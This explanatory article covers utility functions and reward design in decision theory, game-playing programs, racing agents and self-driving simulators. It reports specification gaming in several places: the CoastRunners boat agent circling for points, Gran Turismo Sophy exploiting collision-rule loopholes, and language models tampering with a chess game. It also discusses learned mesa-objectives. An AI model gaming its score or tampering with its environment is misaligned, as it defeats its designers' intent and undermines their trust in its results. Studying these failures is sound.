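# Utility functions as scoring systems for AI: how goals are specified for game players, self-driving cars and customer-service agents

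## What is a utility function, and what does it score?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, such as a finished game, drive or conversation, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The idea comes from the theory of how people choose under uncertainty. AI engineers use it to specify goals. They write a function that scores outcomes, then program or train a system to make that score high on average.

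Take a traveller driving to an airport. Route A takes 30 minutes for certain. Route B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 there is a jam and it takes 60. B is faster on average, since 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes. At 60 minutes, though, the traveller misses the flight, so average minutes are the wrong thing to compare. Suppose the traveller gives 20 minutes a utility of 10, 30 minutes a 9 and 60 minutes a 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

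- Route A: 1 × 9 = 9
- Route B: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

So A is the better choice. The general formula for expected utility, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability if the agent (the person or system choosing) takes action A.

### What the numbers mean

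If we double all the traveller's utilities and add 5, the three outcomes score 25, 23 and 5. Route A then comes to 23 and route B to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21, so route A still scores higher. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days is warmer.

Other changes can affect which option scores higher, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the utility of 30 minutes falls from 9 to 7, the traveller still likes 20 minutes best and 60 least, but A now scores 7, below B's 8. A ranking alone (an ordinal scale) is therefore not enough for choices that involve risk. Those choices also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which an interval or cardinal scale records.

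One can measure the gaps by offering the traveller gambles. On a scale where 60 minutes is 0 and 20 minutes is 10, a utility of 9 for 30 minutes means the traveller would be equally happy with a guaranteed 30-minute trip or with a 90% chance of 20 minutes and a 10% chance of 60. Route B loses because it offers only an 80% chance of the 20-minute trip. The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying the utilities to see when the decision changes. Here it changes at 8, so the traveller only needs to be sure that a guaranteed 30-minute trip is worth more than 8, not that it is worth exactly 9.

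Utility is a measure of an agent's preferences, though it is easily mistaken for something the agent is after. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates the difference with an agent that prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The agent wants the ice cream, and its utility measures only how strongly it wants chocolate relative to other things.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

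In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one number per outcome can capture everything the agent cares about, and averaging those numbers is the right way to handle risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four such conditions, or axioms, which apply to both definite outcomes and gambles over outcomes.

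- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Axioms of rationality*, part of a textbook on planning, has the gloss "You must be able to make up your mind."
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that breaks this rule can lose money by going in a circle, swapping A for B, then B for C, and then paying to get from C back to A.
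- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when the same chance of some third outcome accompanies both. A traveller who prefers route A should go on preferring it on hearing that there is a 10% chance that the airline will cancel the flight anyway.

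An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every option as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the rescaling described above.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then allows each outcome in a more complicated gamble to be replaced with its matching best-or-worst gamble. The result is one large gamble between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the average utility of the original gamble. The agent prefers whichever option offers the larger chance. Averaging therefore follows from the way utility is constructed, and von Neumann and Morgenstern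 admitted that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate."

People do not always obey the axioms, and the most famous violation is of independence. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, a prize depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a certain 2,400 dollars and an option that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice changes only the payment on the 66 tickets, which is now nothing under either option. That leaves 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets against 2,500 on 33, and many people choose the 2,500. Independence requires the same answer both times, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function fits both answers, because the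 first requires 0.34 × U(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.01 × U(0), and the second requires the reverse.

Decision theorists disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. For designers, *Foundations of Computational Agents* reasonably argues that a theory that better describes human choices is not necessarily a better basis for an artificial agent's decisions, although an agent that deals with people has to take account of how they reason.

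Completeness is also open to doubt, and von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted it themselves. A person may have no view on which of two very different things is better, which is not the same as finding them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that a mathematical theory is still possible without completeness, but utility becomes a list of numbers instead of a single number.

The theorem does not determine which preferences are good. A traveller who consistently ranked missed flights above caught ones would satisfy every axiom, and so would a car that consistently preferred collisions. The theorem also does not imply that the agent calculates anything. In Arbital's example, the agent's choices fit a utility of 8 for chocolate, but they would fit 8.1 just as well, and the agent may not contain any such number. An implicit utility function is one that nobody wrote down but that an observer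 ascribes to a system because the system's choices fit it.

The theorem also applies to only one agent at a time. The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so adding a passenger's utilities to a pedestrian's is meaningless until someone decides how to convert one scale to the other. That decision is a value judgement that the axioms don't settle.

### Scoring a long series of choices

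A game, a drive or a conversation involves a series of choices. Its trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number for each step, and the sum of these numbers over a trajectory is the return. The system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its policy towards the actions that earn more reward.

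Different fields have different names for much the same quantities, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out:

| Field | Score for a whole trajectory | Number for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Utility theory | utility | no usual name |
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning, control theory | cost (lower is better) | cost |
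| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no usual name |
| Optimisation | objective | no usual name |

The match is not perfect, because fitness is assigned to a policy and may be its average score over a handful of trials, while "objective" usually means both a policy's expected score and the aim of maximising or minimising it. In machine learning more broadly, a score to minimise is also called a "loss function".

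The airport trip shows how a per-step score can go wrong. If the reward is −1 for every minute on the road, route A has a return of −30 and route B an expected return of −28, so a system maximising expected return takes B and misses one flight in five. Adding a reward of −20 for arriving too late lowers B's expected return to 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−80) = −32, so the system takes A, as the traveller wanted. This works only if the situation at the last step includes the time, because a reward function whose only input is the latest stretch of road cannot distinguish late arrivals from early ones.

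The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of a goal for this to hold. If preferences over whole histories satisfy the four axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues proved that the reward can depend on the latest step alone only if preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. When the same step t is placed before two different histories, the gap in utility between them must be multiplied by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. The utility of step t followed by history h is then r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where r(t) is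 the reward for the step.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a designer who states a goal as a reward can express only goals whose parts are all comparable and share a common measure. Designers can easily accept this restriction without noticing, because writing a reward function feels like a technical step.

A utility function scores the finished game, while an evaluation function forecasts that score by estimating how good an unfinished situation is, such as a chess position at move 20. An error in the evaluation function produces a wrong estimate of who is likely to win, but if the utility function is wrong, winning itself has been defined incorrectly.

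Most practical scores combine several measured quantities, called attributes, such as collisions and travel time. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. This assumes that the value of one attribute never depends on another, which is often false. In a holiday example from *Foundations of Computational Agents*, having both a flight and a hotel room for the same day is worth 100, having neither is worth 20, having only the room is worth 10, and having only the flight is worth 0. The room therefore adds 100 points for someone with a flight and subtracts 10 for someone without one. No single weight for "room" can produce both effects, so the score needs an extra term for having both the room and the flight.

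### Four things that people call the goal

The goal of an AI system can mean what people want from it, the score they wrote down for it, what training led it to pursue, or the preferences an observer infers from its behaviour, and these can all differ.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken (the "ideal specification"). They might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location (the "design specification"). The formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. It has no term for a broken mug, so a robot that cracks the mug while setting it down in the right spot, on time, loses no points.

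Training adds another gap, between the written score and what the system learns to do. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an imaginary system that learns to navigate mazes. The written score is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A policy of going to doors and a policy of going to red things earn the same reward, so the score favours neither. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two policies lead to different actions. The written score can't correct the system after training, because its actions then depend on what it learned. Some trained systems might search internally for actions that do well by a criterion of their own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective. Others may contain no such criterion.

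An observer sees only behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from choices to a score that would explain them, and Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioural objective" as the score that a perfect version of this method would recover. In practice, the observer has a limited sample of choices. Someone who had watched only the red-door mazes could not tell whether the system was seeking doors or red things.

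These distinctions matter for the common claim that every AI system has a utility function, whether explicit or implicit. *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes a similar claim, that any program that acts or gives advice uses some value system. On the loosest reading, everything has a utility function. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap maximises a score of 1 for doing what it in fact does and 0 for anything else. That score fits the bottle cap's behaviour perfectly but cannot be used to predict it. It is still untested whether every AI system has a utility function that an observer could use to predict its future choices.

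## How does a game-playing program tell a good outcome from a bad one?

In a board game, the rules rank the outcomes. A finished game of chess is a win, a draw or a loss, and a designer can write a complete utility function just by scoring these +1, 0 and −1. Choosing a move mid-game is harder, because nobody has won yet.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described an exact solution to this problem and a workable one. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a true value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A program that knew these values would never make a mistake. Some games, such as the matchstick game Nim, have a short formula for them, but no such formula is known for chess. The other way to find them is to follow every line of play to its end. Shannon assumed about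 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ lines for a 40-move game, far too many for any computer to follow.

A real program therefore looks a few moves ahead, stops, and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. Shannon offered an illustration, which in a shortened notation is:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

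Each letter is White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i are for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of which are weak, and m is for legal moves, a measure of mobility. Shannon noted that a full version would need many more terms.

Suppose each side has a king and a queen. White also has a rook and five pawns, one of them isolated, while Black has a bishop and six pawns with no weaknesses. White has 30 legal moves and Black has 24. The kings and queens cancel out, which leaves:

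- Rook: 5 × (1 − 0) = 5
- Bishop: 3 × (0 − 1) = −3
- Pawns: 5 − 6 = −1
- Isolated pawn: −0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.5
- Mobility: 0.1 × (30 − 24) = 0.6

The total is 1.1, so White is ahead by about the value of one pawn.

The piece values come from ordinary chess teaching, while the 0.5 and the 0.1 were Shannon's own rough estimates. The 200 for the king accounts for checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would work. Even if a player promoted all eight pawns to queens, the pieces other than the king would total only 103. Changing the weights changes how the program plays. Shannon noted, for example, that high weights on positional weaknesses would produce a positional style of play.

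The estimate can take many values, although the true value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. For a perfect player, a one-pawn lead that is enough to win is as good as checkmate next move. A player who makes mistakes should prefer to be a queen ahead, because the larger lead leaves more room for error.

The formula gives a misleading score in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the sum puts White nine points ahead for a single move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to apply the formula only after searching ahead to a quiet position. The program also has to assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, which are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the one worth +1.

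### From hand-set weights to learned ones

Shannon suggested that a second program could adjust the weights according to the results of games, but thought the methods he knew of were impractical. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, built a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its own weights, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It scored positions with 16 terms from a list of 38, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces. As it played, it compared its score for an earlier position with a score from looking ahead several moves from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier estimate had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the terms that had been favourable and away from the unfavourable ones. Over a first series of 28 games against itself, its play improved from extremely poor to "better-than-average",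 although the learning was erratic.

Samuel did not let the program change the term for being ahead in pieces, because that term helped define the task. If that term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them.

Handcrafted evaluation lasted much longer in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, used carefully tuned weights for features that grandmasters had devised (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). So did Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016. Its evaluation was a much longer version of Shannon's sum, with terms for king safety, trapped pieces and the value of each piece on each square.

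In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead, at first from records of games and later by playing against themselves.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, starts with only the rules of the game. It plays against itself and gives each finished game a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A neural network takes a position s and estimates the average score from that position, v ≈ E[z | s]. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², along with another error for the network's suggested moves. If v is 0.4 and the game ends in a win, the squared error is 0.36, and training raises the estimate for similar positions.

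In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The hand-written score had shrunk to three numbers, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but the value of a draw was still a judgement. Scoring a draw at 0 makes a certain draw exactly as good as a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. That fits chess tournaments, which award 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. In a league that awards 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, a draw should score −1/3. For a player who must win the last game to take the title, a draw should score −1, the same as a loss.

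### Why counting only wins gives away points

In Go, the player with more points wins, whatever the margin. Each location that a player occupies or surrounds at the end is worth one point. The player who moves second gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. If a program's utility is +1 for any win, winning by 20 points is no better than winning by half a point.

Such a program can easily give away points when it is ahead. Suppose it can defend a disputed corner and win with probability 0.98, or abandon the corner, lose 10 points, and win with probability 0.99. Abandoning the corner has the higher expected utility. If several moves all win for certain, they have the same expected utility, and the program may play any of them.

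*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces the weak endgame moves of AlphaGo and its successors to this kind of score. These moves are mistakes only by a standard that the program's utility function leaves out, but they are still a nuisance for people who want to learn the best move from the program. The score is also a problem in handicap games, where the weaker player gets a head start, because the stronger player may begin so far behind that every move has almost the same, very low estimated chance of winning.

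Samuel had faced a similar problem in checkers. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program that has stored all those positions as wins has no basis for choosing between a move that closes in on the lone king and one that wastes time. Samuel moved the score slightly closer to zero for each move needed to reach the result, so a quick win scores higher than a slow one, and a slow loss scores higher than a quick one.

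### KataGo's utility function

The Go program KataGo values winning, but it also values the margin. Its developer, David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a utility for winning or losing and a second one for the score. Together they make the utility of a game that ends with a lead of x points:

U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part, sign(x), is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, b is the width of the board, 19 for a full-sized game. The arctan function rises steeply around 0 and flattens on both sides, and the factor 2/π keeps the result between −1 and 1. The constant c sets how much the margin counts compared with winning, and x₀ is the margin at which the curve is steepest.

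Take c = 0.5, b = 19 and x₀ = 0, and suppose there are two moves to choose from. The safe move is certain to win by 0.5 points. The ambitious move has a 95% chance of winning by 19.5 points and a 5% chance of losing by 0.5. The three possible results have these utilities:

- Winning by 0.5: 1 + 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(0.5/19) ≈ 1.008
- Winning by 19.5: 1 + 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(19.5/19) ≈ 1.254
- Losing by 0.5: −1 − 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(0.5/19) ≈ −1.008

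The safe move therefore has an expected utility of about 1.01, and the ambitious move has 0.95 × 1.254 − 0.05 × 1.008 ≈ 1.14, so the ambitious move scores higher under KataGo's utility function. Under a win-only utility, the safe move scores higher, because its expected utility is 1 and the ambitious move's is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The safe move would also score higher under KataGo's function if the ambitious move had less than about an 89% chance of winning.

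Because the curve flattens, extra points justify less risk as the winning margin grows. Increasing the margin from 0.5 to 19.5 adds about 0.25 to the utility, but going from 100.5 to 119.5 adds only about 0.01. The margin part of the utility never exceeds c in size, so with c = 0.5 every win scores higher than every loss.

In practice x₀ is rarely 0, because at the start of each search KataGo sets it to the average final margin that its neural network predicts from the current position. If the network predicts a win by 10 points, the safe move in the example scores about 0.85 and the ambitious one about 1.03. The gap is wider than before because the curve is now steepest around these margins. When KataGo is far behind, the same adjustment makes a loss by 20 points score noticeably better than a loss by 40, so the scores still separate better moves from worse ones. Wu added the score term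 to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. He used c = 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

Because x₀ moves with the predicted margin, a win by 10.5 points can have one utility at move 50 and another at move 150. Larger margins always have higher utility, but the differences in utility between them change, which can change the choice between a safe move and a risky one. KataGo therefore maximises a slightly different utility function in each search.

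### Training on the score itself

A simpler way to make a program take margins into account is to use the margin as the utility. The table compares this method with the other two for the two moves above and a third that is effectively a coin toss.

| Move | Win-only utility | Expected margin | KataGo's utility (c = 0.5, x₀ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 95% win by 19.5, 5% loss by 0.5 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 1.14 |
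| 50% win by 10.5, 50% loss by 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

Given a certain win or a coin toss with a larger expected margin, a program that maximises expected margin chooses the coin toss. KataGo's utility function scores the certain win much higher than the coin toss.

Go programmers commonly believed that training a program on the margin of victory didn't work, but Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence either way. They tested the belief on a small 9×9 board, using a version of Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The program trained on the final score difference instead of on whether it won or lost. They stopped training after 1.4 million games of self-play, when the program was no longer improving.

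The resulting program played coherently but not very strongly. It lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, despite having a clear advantage in several of the games. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow victory, and lost as a result. This is the behavior to expect from a program that prefers the coin toss in the table, but Pasqualini and colleagues did not test whether the score target caused it.

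The score-trained program also played against SAI, a program that learned from wins and losses. It won 48% of its games against a version of SAI with an Elo rating of about 3,000, but only 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games.

This was a single training run on a small board, so a better method might still succeed. The set-up also mixed two aims, because the network learned to predict margins, but a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it, by any margin.

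Predicting the score can help a program even if its main goal is to win. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final margin and which player will own each location on the board. When Wu left out these predictions in a two-day test, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. He suggests that a win or loss alone reveals little about which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the ownership predictions show where it went wrong. The test changed only the predictions, so it does not show whether including the margin in KataGo's utility makes the program stronger or weaker.

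### Learning from wins and losses alone

A reward that comes only at the end of a game is hard to learn from if the game is long. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem in Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players build armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The agent gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before then, and its games against itself average about 730 turns. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and rarely captures a general, so it gets almost no information about which moves work.

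One remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, such as a reward for gaining territory. Straka and Schmid's earlier agent, zero v3, used a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It won 71.9% of its games against a version without shaping.

For the new agent, Straka and colleagues left the reward unchanged and made the early games easier. The two generals started only 2 to 6 cells apart, which made captures much more likely. Once the agent could win at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random, they increased the distance. After five stages, the distance reached 17 to 28 cells, as in the full-sized game.

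The final agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. In two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, and won 22 of 23 games against zero v3. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest program that doesn't learn. Each turn, Human.exe tries about 30 plans in a fixed order and plays the first one that applies.

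Straka and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the runs with shaping led by an average of 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the average lead had fallen to 90 points, equivalent to winning about 63% of games, and the best run without shaping was ahead of two of the four runs with shaping.

So shaping made early learning faster. Straka and colleagues think its advantage would keep shrinking with more training, but did not run the comparison long enough to find out. The final agent trained on about ten times as much play as the agents in the comparison. Its results show that a score that records only who won can be enough for superhuman play, at least with plenty of computation and training that starts with easier games.

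### When the score misses the aim

In chess and Go, players are trying to win, so a program can be scored on whether it wins. Many video games have a points system that matches the players' aim only loosely. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

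OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise its points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing. That is reasonable for people, who mostly intend to finish anyway and collect targets on the way, but not for a system that maximises points, because the total from a repeatable reward will eventually exceed a reward that can't be repeated. If a normal race were worth 1,000 points and each circle of the lagoon 100, circling would score more from the eleventh circle on.

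The points seem to have been the whole score, since OpenAI mentions no reward for finishing the race in its account. If so, they were a proxy for finishing. DeepMind (2020) instead describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but a shaping reward is normally added to a reward for the result.

The boat did only what the game allowed, but language models told to win at chess have sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent, as Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025.

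Designers sometimes change a game's scoring to make learning easier. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, a method known as reward clipping. They did this so they could use the same learning settings for several Atari games with very different points systems. However, clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. The agent therefore learns to score often, which doesn't always earn the most points.

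### Teaching a racing agent sportsmanship

Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its designers wanted it to win and to drive fairly, but fairness was much harder to specify. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward function as a hand-tuned weighted sum. The main term is the distance the car has covered along the track since the last step. Other terms penalize leaving the track, hitting a wall and losing grip. On two of the three tracks, the off-track penalty is proportional to the square of the car's speed, to discourage cutting corners.

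Rewarding progress made the agent fast, but did not always make it try to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward for progress without risking a collision. So the designers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and a matching penalty for losing it.

Collisions caused more trouble. Some contact is normal in racing, and human referees, called stewards, decide who was at fault and whether to impose a penalty. The agent received a signal when contact occurred, but the signal didn't indicate who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the designers went from one extreme to the other.

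At first, the score penalised every collision. This made the agent too timid, and it sometimes braked or gave way when other cars came near. In a demonstration with very large penalties, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone. That is a sensible response to the score, since collisions are least likely on an empty track.

The designers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few examples to train a system to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agent found loopholes in every version. In a test about a week before its first public races in July 2021, it pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify it from a real event.

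The final reward function combined both approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. A second penalty, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the speed difference, so it was nine times as large at a difference of 30 km/h as at 10 km/h. On one track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, a third penalty covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault. These selective penalties let the designers punish bad driving more heavily without training the agent to avoid all contact.

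A team of four human drivers beat four copies of the agent 86–70 in July. After improvements to the training, network and rewards, the agents won the October rematch 104–52, although they received two penalties for excessive contact on the Sarthe track. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties in later tests, test drivers and stewards judged the agents much too unsporting.

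The reward function was only partly responsible for the improvement. A penalty for any contact had made the early agent timid but did not have that effect later. Sony AI attributes this to better driving around other cars and a better choice of training opponents. In one comparison, agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they faced stronger opponents. Agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents scored best and caused the fewest questionable collisions.

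## How is good driving turned into a number?

Unlike a race, an ordinary drive has no winner, and no rulebook ranks one safe arrival above another. The people a drive affects also care about different parts of it. A passenger may want a smooth ride and an on-time arrival, while a pedestrian at a crossing wants the car to stop. The company that runs the car needs many trips a day and few crashes, and a regulator may look mainly at crashes and broken traffic laws. Anyone who writes a single score for driving has to decide how to weigh these goals against each other.

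The simulators that researchers use to compare driving systems score driving in contradictory ways. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) that the CARLA simulator penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, has no penalty for running a red light. It deducts comfort points for hard braking and rewards progress heavily, so running the light can raise the score.

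*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuPlan scores driving. A serious fault such as a collision sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of marks for progress along the route, time to a possible collision, keeping to the speed limit, and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. Losing all the marks for comfort therefore lowers the score by 12.5 points out of 100, the same as losing 40% of the marks for progress. Exact replays of the human drivers average 96.4. Among the four weighted parts, their lowest mark is for the speed limit, which people often exceed slightly.

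### One published reward, term by term

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, list every term of the reward function they used to train a simulated car. They trained it on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy it. In each run, 32 vehicles start in an area 200 metres square, and one policy controls all those that move. A run lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and each car gets a reward at every step, which is a tenth of a second. Each car's route has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

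The reward is a weighted sum in which each penalty has its own weight, written as C in the table. The last column gives the highest possible value in waypoints.

| What the car does | Reward | At the highest weight, in waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint | +0.25 | +1 |
| Hits a vehicle or the road border at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v), C from 0 to 1 | −8 at 10 m/s |
| Crosses the stop line at a red light | −C, C from 0 to 1 | −4 |
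| Accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step, C from 0 to 0.01 | −0.4 per second |
| Drives 1 metre from its preferred line in the lane | about −0.97C per step, C up to 0.0025 | −0.1 per second |
| Faces against the lane's direction | about −C per step, C up to 0.025 | −1 per second |
| Moves along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.00025 per step | +0.01 per second |

The full lane-keeping term is C × (−d + 0.05/e^(d − 0.5)), where d is the distance in metres from the preferred line. It gives a tiny reward for driving on the line and a penalty for driving more than about 8 centimetres from it.

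The collision weight, C, makes the biggest difference. For a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), a collision with C = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 from the score. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, so a car that hits another vehicle to reach one still gains 0.05. With C = 1, the same collision subtracts 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, the most any route contains. If C is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the car's run, so a car with four waypoints left also loses the 1 point it could still have scored.

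The ratio between two weights can matter more than either weight alone. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can avoid a collision only by braking at 4 m/s², its hardest setting. Stopping takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, and at the highest comfort weight the total penalty is 0.25. If the collision weight is 0.1, the penalty for hitting the other vehicle at full speed is only 0.2, so the crash scores better than the emergency stop. Knox and colleagues made similar calculations in their review of 19 driving papers.

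### Why each car gets random weights

Sisask and colleagues wanted some of the cars to be this reckless. They took the idea from Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. Every car draws its weights at random at the start of each run, and the policy receives them as inputs, alongside the car's speed and surroundings. This lets a single neural network learn to drive carefully when the collision weight is high and to push its way through when it is low. Without those inputs, the penalty for the same crash might be 0.2 in one run and 2 in the next for no reason the policy could detect, and it could learn only a compromise.

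One purpose of varying the weights is to fill the roads with different kinds of driver. In Gigaflow, some cars are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of other cars, so it has to learn to cope with drivers whose intentions it can't observe.

Training with random weights also lets designers choose a driving style later, without retraining. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes Gigaflow's policy more likely to run a red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the policy drives as much like an ideal recorded driver as possible. So someone still has to choose the weights for the car that goes on the road. Jaeger and colleagues add that learning so many styles at once may take more training.

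The Tartu results show that the weights affect behaviour, but only up to a point. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected if the weights made no difference. Raising the weight for hitting the road border above 0.25 had no further effect. Sisask and colleagues think this is because a car has little to gain from hitting the border, so a modest penalty is enough.

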